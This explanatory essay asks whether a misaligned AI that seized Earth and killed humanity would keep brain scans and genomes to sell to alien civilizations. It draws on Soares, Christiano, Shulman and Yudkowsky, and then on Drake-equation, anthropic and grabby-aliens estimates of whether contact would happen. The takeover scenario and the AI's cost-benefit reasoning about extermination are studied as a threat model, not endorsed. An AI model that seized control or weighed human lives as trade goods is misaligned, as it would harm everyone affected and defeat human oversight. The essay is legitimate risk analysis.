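# What a misaligned AI could expect to gain by keeping human records to sell to aliens

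## The idea and the calculation behind it

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often consider a future in which an AI system seizes control of the world and uses the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes. People would probably not survive this. Some of these researchers add that an AI with no concern for people might still store detailed information about them before destroying them, because it could later meet an alien civilization willing to trade for that information. Whether the AI would do this depends on the resources needed to keep the records, what aliens might give for them and how likely a sale is. Nobody can measure these quantities today, and most published figures are guesses, but a short calculation can combine them.

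Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expects that an AI with full control and no motive to protect anyone would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere. Once it has control, and just before that growth starts, the AI can choose whether to scan brains, sequence genomes and copy libraries. It can always erase the files later if it concludes that nobody will ever want them, but it can't recover the contents of a brain that no longer exists.

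A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended, and the one in this scenario has also taken effectively all power on Earth. Human records are stored information about people, from texts and genomes to brain scans detailed enough to restore a mind. The AI's holdings are all the matter and energy it will eventually control, possibly a great many galaxies. Costs and prices are easiest to compare as fractions of those holdings. Contact happens when the AI's expanding territory meets another civilization's and the two can deal directly.

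### Where the idea comes from

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI risk, described such a sale in a 2022 essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The AI in the essay is a paperclip maximizer, a stock example of a system that values only the number of paperclips in the universe. Some people who follow decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, had thought that a sophisticated enough AI would leave humanity a few stars because it would be generally disposed to cooperate with other reasoners. Soares replied that such an AI cooperates only when doing so yields more paperclips. People who built it by accident, and who could not tell in advance whether it would keep a bargain, give it no reason to hand anything over.

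Aliens are in a better position, because they may control resources that the AI wants and does not have. Soares grants that the AI might scan human brains and save the scans in case it later meets an advanced civilization that would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might make that trade, then restore the people and give them a small territory to live in. He thinks that if humanity built a well-behaved AI and then met an AI that had wiped out its creators, humanity might do the same for those creators.

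Soares took little comfort from this. Humanity would not be a party to the trade, it would have lost almost everything it could have had, and its remaining hope would depend on the competence and compassion of aliens. The essay also contains an early form of the calculation. Soares observes that friendly aliens can influence the AI only as far as they are willing to pay it in paperclips, so goodwill alone would not change what it does.

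Selling records to aliens would be causal trade, an exchange between parties who can reach each other. The AI would hand over the records in return for matter, energy or finished goods, and each side could see what it had received. In acausal trade, the parties never meet, and each acts on a prediction of how the other would behave. For example, two AIs in regions that can never exchange signals might each do something the other values because each expects the other to reason the same way. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* proposes a mutually beneficial "acausal" deal among humans, AI and any other future intelligence, including aliens.

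The difference matters because acausal trade works only for an AI that accepts some disputed views about rational choice, while causal trade requires much less. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), compares several decision theories and reaches its most pessimistic conclusion about an AI that follows causal decision theory, which recommends whatever action causes the best expected result. Such an AI would spare humanity only if it expected people to be causally useful. Records it could sell would be causally useful, so even this AI could have grounds for keeping them. Soares doubts that either kind of trade will do much for humanity, but advises anyone with such hopes to discuss sales made to aliens at the border of the AI's territory, because the acausal version adds a step that makes mistakes easier without adding to the basic hope.

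### The dispute of 2023

The following year the idea became part of an argument about whether misaligned AI would kill everyone. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) claims that an AI wholly indifferent to people would destroy them, because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the Sun, and because people left alone might build a competing AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, objected in the comments that Soares had not put numbers on any of this. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI a billionth of its resources or less. If so, even a very weak reason to keep people or to be rid of them would outweigh the gain in resources, and the debate ought to be about those weak reasons. He still put the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%, and thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AI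 systems, in which one side could lose its share of everything by delaying a few days. An AI in that position might have no time to scan anybody, so the choice about records applies to an AI that has already secured its power.

Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but thought hardly anyone was asking about that possibility. In his experience, people who ask why an AI would kill them want to know why it would not leave them alone or come to care about them, and are not thinking of an alien zoo. Later in the same thread, he included alien buyers among the "galaxy-brained" reasons for hope (slang for reasoning too elaborate to trust). He called such reasons relatively implausible but said he was not claiming high confidence.

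Carl Shulman, who has written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how humans and AI systems might share resources, thought this concession was too large to treat as a side issue. An AI that does not value people for their own sake may still value them for trade or science, and it may be unsure how other powerful beings would react to their destruction. Shulman argued that these considerations matter a great deal when such small shares of resources are at stake. He also worried that telling people death is nearly certain, if it is not, would mislead them about what they care about most. Most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies.

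Another participant asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so some could want humans even if the average one does not. This is a fair reply. The trade argument can hold even if we are pessimistic about both AI and aliens, because it requires only one sufficiently wealthy buyer somewhere along the border.

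Soares and his critics were partly answering different questions. His post asks what an indifferent AI does in the simplest case, and he may well be right about that. Christiano and Shulman were asking what such an AI does once it has considered everything, including small chances of large payments. Showing that the AI would give up very little does not settle their question either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) makes this point with a comparison. An AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for the Earth. Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with some $170 billion, does not send strangers $77.18, the same share of his fortune, merely because he can afford it.

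That is true, but he might well spend $77.18 on something with a decent chance of selling for $1,000. The comparison refutes the claim that a low cost is a reason in itself, but it doesn't refute the trade argument, because a possible sale is an ordinary commercial reason. The remaining question is whether the possible sale is worth more than the cost.

### The rule

The usual way to make choices like this is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results. For example, someone clearing out an attic finds a box of old comics. Storing the box will cost $10, and there is perhaps a 1 in 50 chance that a collector will eventually pay $1,000 for it. The expected value of keeping the box is $20, which is more than the storage cost, so keeping it makes sense even though the owner will probably never sell it.

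The AI's choice has the same form, with the chance of a sale split into stages. Keeping the records is worthwhile if

P(contact) × P(willing buyer, given contact) × P(sale completes, given a buyer) × price > cost

P(contact) is the probability that the AI's territory ever meets another civilization's. P(willing buyer, given contact) is the probability that at least one of the civilizations it meets would give up resources to obtain human records, for any reason, such as compassion or curiosity. P(sale completes, given a buyer) is the probability that the two sides carry out the exchange. The price is what the AI receives from a completed sale, as a fraction of its holdings. Information can be copied, so several buyers may pay for the same scans, in which case the price is the sum of their payments. The cost includes making the records, storing them until contact, and any territory the AI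 permanently loses because it started expanding later.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of contact is 1 in 2, the chance of a willing buyer is 1 in 100, and the chance that the sale goes through is 1 in 5. The AI then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid. If the price is a billionth of the AI's holdings, the records have an expected value of a trillionth of those holdings, and the AI should make them if they cost less than that.

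Dividing the cost of keeping the records by the combined probability gives the break-even price, the lowest payment that would make them worth keeping. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance and a cost of a ten-trillionth of the AI's holdings, the break-even price is a ten-billionth of those holdings. For an AI that will control a billion galaxies, that is a tenth of a galaxy, or some billions of stars. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* warned against dismissing a billionth of the reachable resources as trivial, since it could be an entire galaxy that the AI would otherwise use. The warning also applies to buyers, who must give up something on that scale.

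Because the rule multiplies its factors, one very small factor can make the result very small even if the others are large. Each probability is also conditional on the previous stage. For example, the probability that aliens would buy the records depends on the civilizations the AI would actually meet, which may differ a good deal from alien life in general.

The third factor combines several difficulties about which almost nothing is known. The two sides must understand each other well enough to agree on terms, and the buyer must then be convinced that the records are genuine. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* raises a related problem about living people, which is that if an AI can easily fake evidence of their well-being, distant observers may stop asking for it. Records have the same problem because an AI able to restore a human mind could perhaps invent one, and a buyer who wanted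 the people who actually lived would have to rule that out. A buyer that examines a scan closely enough to authenticate it may also have copied it.

Finally, each side must trust the other to deliver. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that advanced AIs could establish this trust by inspecting each other's minds, or by jointly building a third AI that both trust. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* objects that letting a stranger of unknown ability inspect one's workings is dangerous because it could expose weaknesses, and that the stranger may be skilled enough to look honest while hiding other aims. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither yields a figure, so a single number between zero and one for all of this is about as much detail as the evidence supports.

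A different complaint, from a second commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that the rule counts only one kind of customer. The commenter compares the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so large, and notes that anyone who reasons this way must allow for many gods who want different things. Some aliens might pay for a living human civilization with its own star, others for an untouched copy from the moment of takeover. This weakens the case for confidently predicting that people would live on in comfort. It has much less force against keeping records, which the commenter thinks would appeal to the widest range of buyers. The AI could use them to rebuild people, or even the solar system, on request, and would lose only customers who insist on the uninterrupted original.

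The rule doesn't address whether any of this would count as survival. Being stored as a scan that is never run is hard to tell apart from death, and Greenblatt, who takes trade seriously as a motive, agrees that it amounts to death. An AI could find the records well worth keeping and still never restore anyone, because no buyer came.

### Whose probabilities count

The probabilities in the rule are the AI's own estimates when it decides. Its decision to keep records depends on whether it thinks a sale is likely enough, not on whether aliens exist. If it wrongly concluded that it was alone, it would have no reason to keep records for sale, even if there were many generous buyers. Human estimates matter as approximations of what the AI, a far more capable reasoner, would believe.

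The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the AI can find out before it has to choose. Suppose a well-informed person today puts the chance of contact at 1 in 10. The AI might reach the same estimate from the same evidence, in which case it will certainly make the records if they take few enough resources. Or it might be able to find out whether contact will happen, in which case there is a 9 in 10 chance that it learns no one is coming and makes no records. The human estimate is the same in both cases, but the chance that anyone gets recorded is ten times higher in the first.

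The first case looks closer to the truth. The AI must decide early, before it has built its largest computers or sent probes far from home. As the commenter who preferred stored copies points out, it will still be unsure who is out there and what they would bid. Soares has argued that a superintelligence could become extremely confident about some things, with as little as a 1 in 10^24 chance of being wrong, which is roughly the chance that 80 coin tosses all come up heads. But his example was whether the AI's makers had understood its code well enough to bargain with it, which the AI could investigate by examining the makers themselves. It would have no comparable evidence about a civilization whose light has not yet reached the Earth.

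## Estimating whether other civilizations exist

An AI can sell records to aliens only if another civilization exists, so the chance of contact can't be higher than the chance that there is one. Nobody has found evidence of one. Many scientists find this strange, for reasons that *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) lists: planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere we can see, life appeared early in the Earth's history, and the universe is very large and very old. The conflict between these reasons to expect other civilizations and the lack of evidence for them is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The same paper credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox in 1975.

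### Averages and empty galaxies

People who want a number usually start from the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the Milky Way are detectable at any one time:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. Then f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life starts, f_i the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, f_c the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and L the number of years they stay detectable. Astronomers have data on the first three factors. The rest are mostly guesses, and people commonly enter one best guess for each and multiply.

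The AI needs to know the chance that any other civilization exists, and the average number expected can be a badly misleading guide to it. Suppose a galaxy has a million habitable planets, and the chance that a civilization arises on any one of them is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion. In the first case there will be about 10,000 civilizations, and in the second there will almost certainly be none. The chance that the galaxy is empty is therefore about one half, even though the average of 5,000 civilizations makes that look impossible.

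Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give an example closer to the real equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives a chance of 1 in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But when they drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

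### How much nobody knows about the origin of life

The same researchers then examined published estimates of N from the Drake equation, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million. They took the values that different scientists had given for each factor and multiplied them in random combinations. The average was 53 million civilizations, but 30% of the combinations gave fewer than one in the Galaxy. About 10% gave so few that humanity would be alone in the observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us.

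"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also includes an estimate based on the researchers' own judgement of the science. For most factors, it spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, such as from 1 to 100 new stars a year and from 100 years to 10 billion years of detectability. For the origin of life, the median is one start per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

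Nearly everything else in the paper follows from this very wide uncertainty. The paper argues that the range should be this wide because nobody knows how ordinary chemistry first produced something able to evolve. The amount of suitable material on a young planet could vary by a factor of 10^20 or more, and the rate at which the right reaction happens in it is even less certain. The paper illustrates this with a protein that finds its folded shape by random trial, which would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected for ones that do, but the first steps towards life came before evolution began.

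With these inputs, the average N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance of fewer than one civilization in the Galaxy is 52%, and the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe is 38%. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic published value only lowers these figures to 41% and 32%. Making life 10 billion times easier to start also has little effect. Narrowing the spread has a large effect. If the standard deviation is 5 orders of magnitude instead of 50, a rough calculation puts the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe below 1%. The 38% therefore mostly reflects ignorance about chemistry. A superintelligence might be less ignorant, and it could study the question on Earth before deciding what to scan.

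### What the silence adds

Finding no other civilizations should make us more confident that we are alone, but how much more depends on what we think the observation rules out. Sandberg and colleagues worked through several possibilities.

| What the observation establishes | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting estimate) | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
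| None within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a large survey of galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| None has ever permanently settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Our failure to pick up radio signals hardly changes the estimate of whether other civilizations exist. In the model in Spahn and Teufl's *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), each habitable planet moves at random among four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it broadcasts. We hear from a planet only if it is within 500 light-years and its broadcasts reach Earth during the 65 years we have been listening. Even if 60% of stars have a habitable planet, the median chance that we would have heard something by now, across 100,000 random settings of the model, is below 42%. It falls to about 5% if civilizations typically take as long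 to appear as ours did.

Our chance of having heard another civilization depends heavily on how far away its signals can be detected. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (Civiletti, 2025) assumes that signals remain detectable across the Milky Way. In that simplified model, about 630 civilizations broadcasting for about 630 years each would give us a 99% chance of having heard at least one.

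Neither result changes the estimate for the observable universe, because both concern broadcasts within the Galaxy. Spahn and Teufl also assume that life takes between a million and 10 billion years to start on an average planet, which excludes the much longer delays that make an empty universe plausible.

The absence of settlers is more informative and more relevant to a sale, since the most likely buyers are civilizations that spread. But the last row of the table assumes that civilizations can settle the Galaxy and that the settlements last. The more doubtful these assumptions are, the closer the estimate should stay to the starting one. The silence is also weak evidence about whether civilizations die young. In these calculations, it lowers the median estimate of f_l by a factor of 7 to 10^37, but the median estimate of L by a factor of 2 at most.

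### Whether our own existence counts

None of this uses the fact that we know of one civilization. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued against using it. He imagines a farmer who is losing wheat to either mice or rats and catches a mouse in a trap that is too small for a rat. The catch isn't evidence that mice are taking the wheat, because the trap couldn't have caught a rat. Similarly, the first planet that anyone examines is their own, which must have life on it whether life is common or rare, so finding life there isn't evidence for either.

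The early start of life on Earth has a similar weakness as evidence that life is common. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, it will exist only on planets where life started early. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner allowed for this in 2012 and found that their estimate of how readily life arises still depended almost entirely on the assumptions they began with.

Carter also thought the timing of our own appearance suggests that intelligence is rare. The time that evolution typically takes to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with how long a star burns, so one is probably much longer than the other. If evolution typically took much less time than a star burns, intelligence should have appeared early in the Earth's habitable period. It appeared late, so Carter concluded that evolution usually takes far longer than a star lasts.

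Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, rejects the claim that our existence tells us nothing. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it then lands heads three times in a row. We should ask how likely three heads were before the tosses, which leaves a 1 in 9 chance that the coin is fair. It would clearly be a mistake to say that the result is certain on either hypothesis, and so supports neither, because the tosses have already happened. Whitmire would treat life on Earth the same way, and ask how likely it was before it started.

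The coin is a poor comparison because somebody would have been there to see tails, whereas Carter's argument is about outcomes that nobody would be there to see. A closer comparison is a crowd of people who each toss a coin three times, where only those who get three heads may speak. Somebody will probably speak whichever kind of coin they have, so it is much less clear what that person should conclude. Whitmire also makes a stronger claim, that life starts on nearly every Earth-like planet, but he begins by giving the "easy" hypothesis a probability close to 1, so the evidence can raise it very little.

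Baak and Snoek (2026) take up Whitmire's objection in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* but draw a weaker conclusion. They apply the Drake equation to the whole observable universe and count humanity among the civilizations it has to predict. If a model predicts n civilizations on average, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). At n = 0.051 that chance is 5%. They exclude any model with a lower n because it makes humanity's existence less likely than 1 in 20.

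They then reran the 2018 calculation with this limit. The share of possibilities with fewer than one expected civilization fell from 48% to 32% for the Galaxy and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe. The 2018 figure for the observable universe was 38%, not 26%, and they attribute the difference to an unusually flat tail in the original distribution. More likely, they entered the spread of 50 in natural-logarithm units, each less than half an order of magnitude, rather than in orders of magnitude. With the original spread, the same limit gives about 1.6%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their main point.

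The limit depends on the region chosen. If we required at least 0.051 expected civilizations in the Milky Way alone, the same reasoning would give more than three billion in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek instead use the observable universe because it is the largest group of stars available and so gives the most cautious limit. But the observable universe extends only as far as light has had time to travel, and space probably continues far beyond it. If the whole universe has ten billion times as many stars, the reasoning requires only that humanity was likely to arise somewhere among all of them. The limit then drops to about 5 in a trillion per observable universe, and the 2.4% rises to roughly 15%. In a large enough universe, their limit excludes almost nothing. They acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute the premise, and they leave the effect of the silence for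 later work.

### Two assumptions about observers

Much of this disagreement is over which of two rules to use. Lukas Finnveden's 2019 essay *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* explains both. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in a suitable group, and your existence shows only that there is at least one observer like you. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, so a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how many observers like you it predicts.

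For example, suppose the universe is equally likely to contain 1,000 civilizations like ours or just one. SSA leaves the odds even, since somebody like us exists either way. SIA makes the crowded universe 1,000 times as likely. SSA leads to the 2018 figures if the universe is very large, and supports something like Baak and Snoek's update if the universe is no larger than the part we can observe. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) likewise includes a term for the evidence that anybody exists.

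SIA gives a very different answer. Finnveden estimates that there are about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets from which a civilization travelling at 80% of the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now. SIA favours a high probability of a civilization arising on each planet, but since none has arrived, a probability above about 1 in 10^15 is almost impossible. These two effects balance where the expected number of visiting civilizations is roughly one. The median estimate is 3.9 × 10^−17 per planet, or about 0.7 expected visitors.

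This estimate barely depends on how hard it is to start life. Finnveden assumed, very pessimistically, that life starts once per 10^100 planets. Changing this to once per planet moves the median only to 4.0 × 10^−17. In the essay's simulations, by the time probes from Earth arrive, other civilizations have already taken 95% of the space the probes could ever reach. Those civilizations would eventually have reached 64% of the rest (about 70% in the essay's summary). So under SIA, an AI that expands beyond the Galaxy is almost certain to meet another civilization.

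One reason for caution is that SIA favours crowded universes so strongly that *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the result as a version of the Fermi paradox, and takes it as support for a hypothesis in which civilizations fall victim to destructive "infections". Another is Katja Grace's point that SIA also predicts we will never leave the solar system, because civilizations that stay at home can be extremely common without anyone noticing. Finnveden sets such cases aside by assuming that at least 1 in 10,000 civilizations eventually spreads between galaxies. That is acceptable for deciding what an expanding AI should do, but the near-certainty of company then holds only if intergalactic travel is practical. A commenter under the essay accepted the rough size of the estimates but doubted the exact figures. Finnveden agreed, and was more confident in the broader claim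 that aliens would on average fill between 30% and 95% of space if we never left home.

Researchers who model contact have to make the same choice. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Robin Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA in their model of fast-expanding "grabby" civilizations, while Jay Olson and Toby Ord used SIA.

Nobody knows which rule a misaligned AI would follow, but it might act as SIA recommends without accepting SIA. Finnveden favours anthropic decision theory, in which an agent keeps SSA's probabilities but treats its choice as one that all its copies make too. If the agent has many copies whenever civilizations are common, choosing well in that case matters more. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across the whole universe would then prepare for aliens just as SIA recommends. An AI that follows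 causal decision theory would not, since its choice doesn't cause its copies to choose the same way.

If we think SSA and SIA are equally likely to be right, the chance that other civilizations exist in the observable universe is roughly 60% to 80%. This averages the chance under SSA in a very large universe, which is between 15% and 61% depending on how much evidence the absence of settlers provides, with the chance under SIA, which is close to 100%. The range is only as reliable as the assumption of an even split, but putting the chance that we are alone near 2% or near 85% requires confidence about a question that philosophers have not settled.

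### From existence to contact

Even if a model predicts fewer than one civilization on average, there may be others to contact. If the predicted average for the observable universe is exactly one, and we already know of one, Baak and Snoek calculate a 42% chance that there is at least one more. At an average of 0.5, the chance is still 23%. The difference between expecting fewer than one civilization and being alone nearly disappears when the estimate covers dozens of orders of magnitude, because few of the possible values are near one. Sandberg and colleagues found that accounting for this difference changed one of their results by only 1%.

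The observable universe is also much larger than the reachable universe, the region that a civilization leaving Earth now could ever get to. We can see matter that is now about 46 billion light-years away. Because space is expanding, Finnveden calculates that probes leaving today at 80% of the speed of light could reach only galaxies now within about 10 billion light-years, or about 1% of the observable volume. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is one, the chance of another in the reachable part is therefore below 1%, compared with 42% for the whole observable universe. Under the much broader 2018 estimate, counting only the reachable part lowers the chance of another civilization by only one or two percentage points.

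Contact is possible with a civilization that starts outside that region, because it may be travelling too. Two civilizations that set out today at that speed could meet if their home galaxies are now up to about 20 billion light-years apart. A civilization that set out earlier could come from farther away. One that began expanding 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume that we can.

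Finally, the Drake equation counts civilizations that emit signals, while a sale requires one that the AI can meet, and the two numbers can be very different. If civilizations broadcast for 1,000 years on average, then for each one broadcasting now there may have been ten million others during the Galaxy's 10-billion-year history. If even one of those began to expand before it stopped broadcasting, it could be a buyer today, though the equation would leave it out. The Galaxy could also be full of civilizations that broadcast but never expand. Finnveden's version replaces f_c with the fraction of civilizations that eventually send probes to other galaxies, and drops L on the assumption that a civilization spread over many galaxies will not die out.

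## Estimating the chance and date of contact

The chance of contact depends on how many civilizations there are and, because space is expanding, on how far they can travel and when they set out.

### How far apart two civilizations can be

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach all the galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light-years, but only those. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. The limit exists because the remaining distance grows as the light travels. Light would take about 16 billion years to reach galaxies that are now 10 billion light-years away, but it would never reach those at the 16.5 billion light-year limit.

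A traveller's range is proportional to its speed. At half the speed of light, the radius is 8.25 billion light-years and the volume is an eighth of what it would be at the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light, the radius is about 13 billion light-years, more than the 10 billion Finnveden calculated. Ord assumes that ships stop often and accelerate again, because cosmic expansion gradually slows anything that coasts. A ship that only coasted could lose as much as half its range.

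Two civilizations that expand towards each other at almost the speed of light could meet if they start up to 33 billion light-years apart, twice as far as either could travel alone. Civilizations 20 billion light-years apart, for example, could never reach each other's homes but would meet in the middle about 16 billion years from now. Doubling the distance multiplies the volume by eight, so the number of civilizations the AI might meet is also about eight times as large. Ord puts the absolute limit, for meeting something that set out at the Big Bang, at 79.4 billion light-years.

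As a rough calculation, suppose the AI and all other expanding civilizations travel at 80% of the speed of light and start at about the same time. The AI can then meet civilizations in a region 18% as large as the observable universe. If the observable universe contains one other such civilization on average, the chance that at least one is within range is 17%. With ten it is 84%, and with thirty it is over 99%. Few of the possible values for this average lie between one and thirty, so the chance of contact is close to the chance that there are more than a handful of expanding civilizations per observable universe.

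The AI would have to send copies of its records out with its ships. An outpost more than about 8 billion light-years from Earth could never get a message home, so it couldn't request a file when a buyer turned up.

All these limits assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit to how far a civilization could travel, and an AI that waited long enough could meet even very rare neighbours.

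### Three observations and a model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how many expanding civilizations there are and when we would meet one. A civilization is "grabby" in this paper if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. A misaligned AI that spread from Earth would count as grabby. In the paper's model, no civilization like ours can arise in space that a grabby civilization already controls.

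The model has three parameters: how steeply the rate of new civilizations rises over time, how frequent they are overall, and how fast they expand. Each is estimated from a different observation.

The first parameter comes from the theory of hard steps, which grew out of Carter's argument that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. Suppose life must pass through several steps in order, such as the first living cell and the first animal. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. If a planet is habitable for a time T and a step takes a time a on average, the chance of completing that step is about T/a. The chance of completing two hard steps is about T²/(2a₁a₂), because the second can't start until the first has finished. In general,

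P(all n hard steps completed within T) ∝ Tⁿ

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Biologists have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell.

On the rare planets where all n hard steps happen within the available time T, each step and the time left over at the end average T/(n + 1), even if one step is a thousand times harder than another. A harder step makes success less likely, but on the planets that succeed, it had to fit into the same limited time as the other steps.

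Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n, the number of hard steps, from the Earth's history. They take the total habitable time as 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain for complex life. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about four hard steps. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years between the Earth becoming habitable and life appearing gives more than twelve. They choose six as a middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Two intervals that differ by a factor of about three are weak evidence, but even with three steps the power law is steep enough to strongly favour long-lived planets.

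The researchers use the current date to estimate how common grabby civilizations are. Humanity might start one within about ten million years, which is very soon by cosmic standards. The researchers assume that this would be a typical time for one to start, so today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is like a random draw from the dates on which grabby civilizations begin. The date is informative even if humanity never expands.

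Researchers estimate the expansion speed of grabby civilizations from the fact that we see no alien territory in the sky. Suppose a civilization starts 5 billion light-years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light reaches us after 5 billion years and its ships after about 5.6 billion, so we could see it for only 0.6 billion years before it arrived. At half the speed of light, we could see it for 5 billion years. If grabby civilizations were common and slow, a young civilization would usually see several of them. We see none, so either they are fast or there are few to see. Within the model, speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence very poorly, and the researchers conclude that the true speed is more than half the speed of light.

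### Why human earliness suggests a deadline

None of these observations shows that grabby civilizations exist. The argument that they do starts from the claim that humans have appeared surprisingly early.

About 95% of stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars also stay habitable for longer, the power law makes them far more likely to produce civilizations, most of which will appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues combine the power law with estimates of when stars with habitable planets form and how long those stars last. They find that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

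Grabby civilizations would explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If they will soon fill the universe, no young civilization can appear in empty space after that. Most of the late arrivals in the original calculation would then never exist, and humanity's date would be ordinary among the civilizations that do. This explanation works however life evolves elsewhere. A rival explanation, that planets around small, long-lived stars are nearly all uninhabitable, requires life to be possible only in conditions much like the Earth's.

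### What the model predicts

To get dates from the model, Hanson and colleagues scatter possible starting points for civilizations at random through a simulated volume, with more of them at later times. They delete any that fall inside territory an earlier civilization has taken. The remaining civilizations expand until they collide. They then match the simulation's clock to ours by assuming that today's date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of starting dates.

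"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, although none has reached us and we can't see any. It estimates that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that if a civilization from Earth starts expanding soon, it could meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

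| | Six hard steps, half the speed of light | Twelve hard steps, three quarters of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of having met another civilization within | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% chance | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% chance | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

This is good news for an AI hoping to sell records, because it would have neighbours to trade with, but sharing the reachable universe with them would leave it with much less. At the density of galaxies the researchers use, 30 million galaxies fill a sphere with a radius of about 1.5 billion light-years. That is less than a thousandth of the volume the AI could reach at nearly the speed of light if nobody else were there.

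The AI would probably have several neighbours. In the model, grabby civilizations fill all of space, so the AI would eventually border other civilizations on every side. Crystals that grow from random points until they touch typically have about a dozen neighbours each, and territories that form this way should have a similar number.

The AI might also come across civilizations that never expanded. If there are a thousand of these for every grabby one, it would find about a thousand, or their ruins, inside its own territory. They would be poor customers because they have little to offer that the AI couldn't simply take, so the estimate of P(contact) below counts only civilizations able to hold their own territory. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if each quiet civilization lasts a million years, there would have to be more than ten million of them per grabby one for us to expect even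 one active in the Milky Way today. The AI's first serious customer would almost certainly come from another galaxy.

### What the criticisms change

The model's estimate of expansion speed depends on grabby civilizations being easy to see, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that civilizations may expand without becoming conspicuous. Surveys that look for civilizations using most of a galaxy's starlight could have missed one that used much less. Ord describes how a civilization could hide deliberately by delaying any conspicuous activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer get ahead of the frontier, so that outsiders would see nothing until the ships arrived.

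If civilizations are hard to see, we can infer little from an empty-looking sky about how fast they expand. Slower expansion would shrink their territories but hardly change the dates of contact. In the simulations, halving everyone's speed also halves the average distance between civilizations, so they take just as long to meet and each ends up with an eighth as many galaxies. Hanson and colleagues accept that alien territory might look only subtly different from the rest of the sky, and suggest searching for its circular edges in that case.

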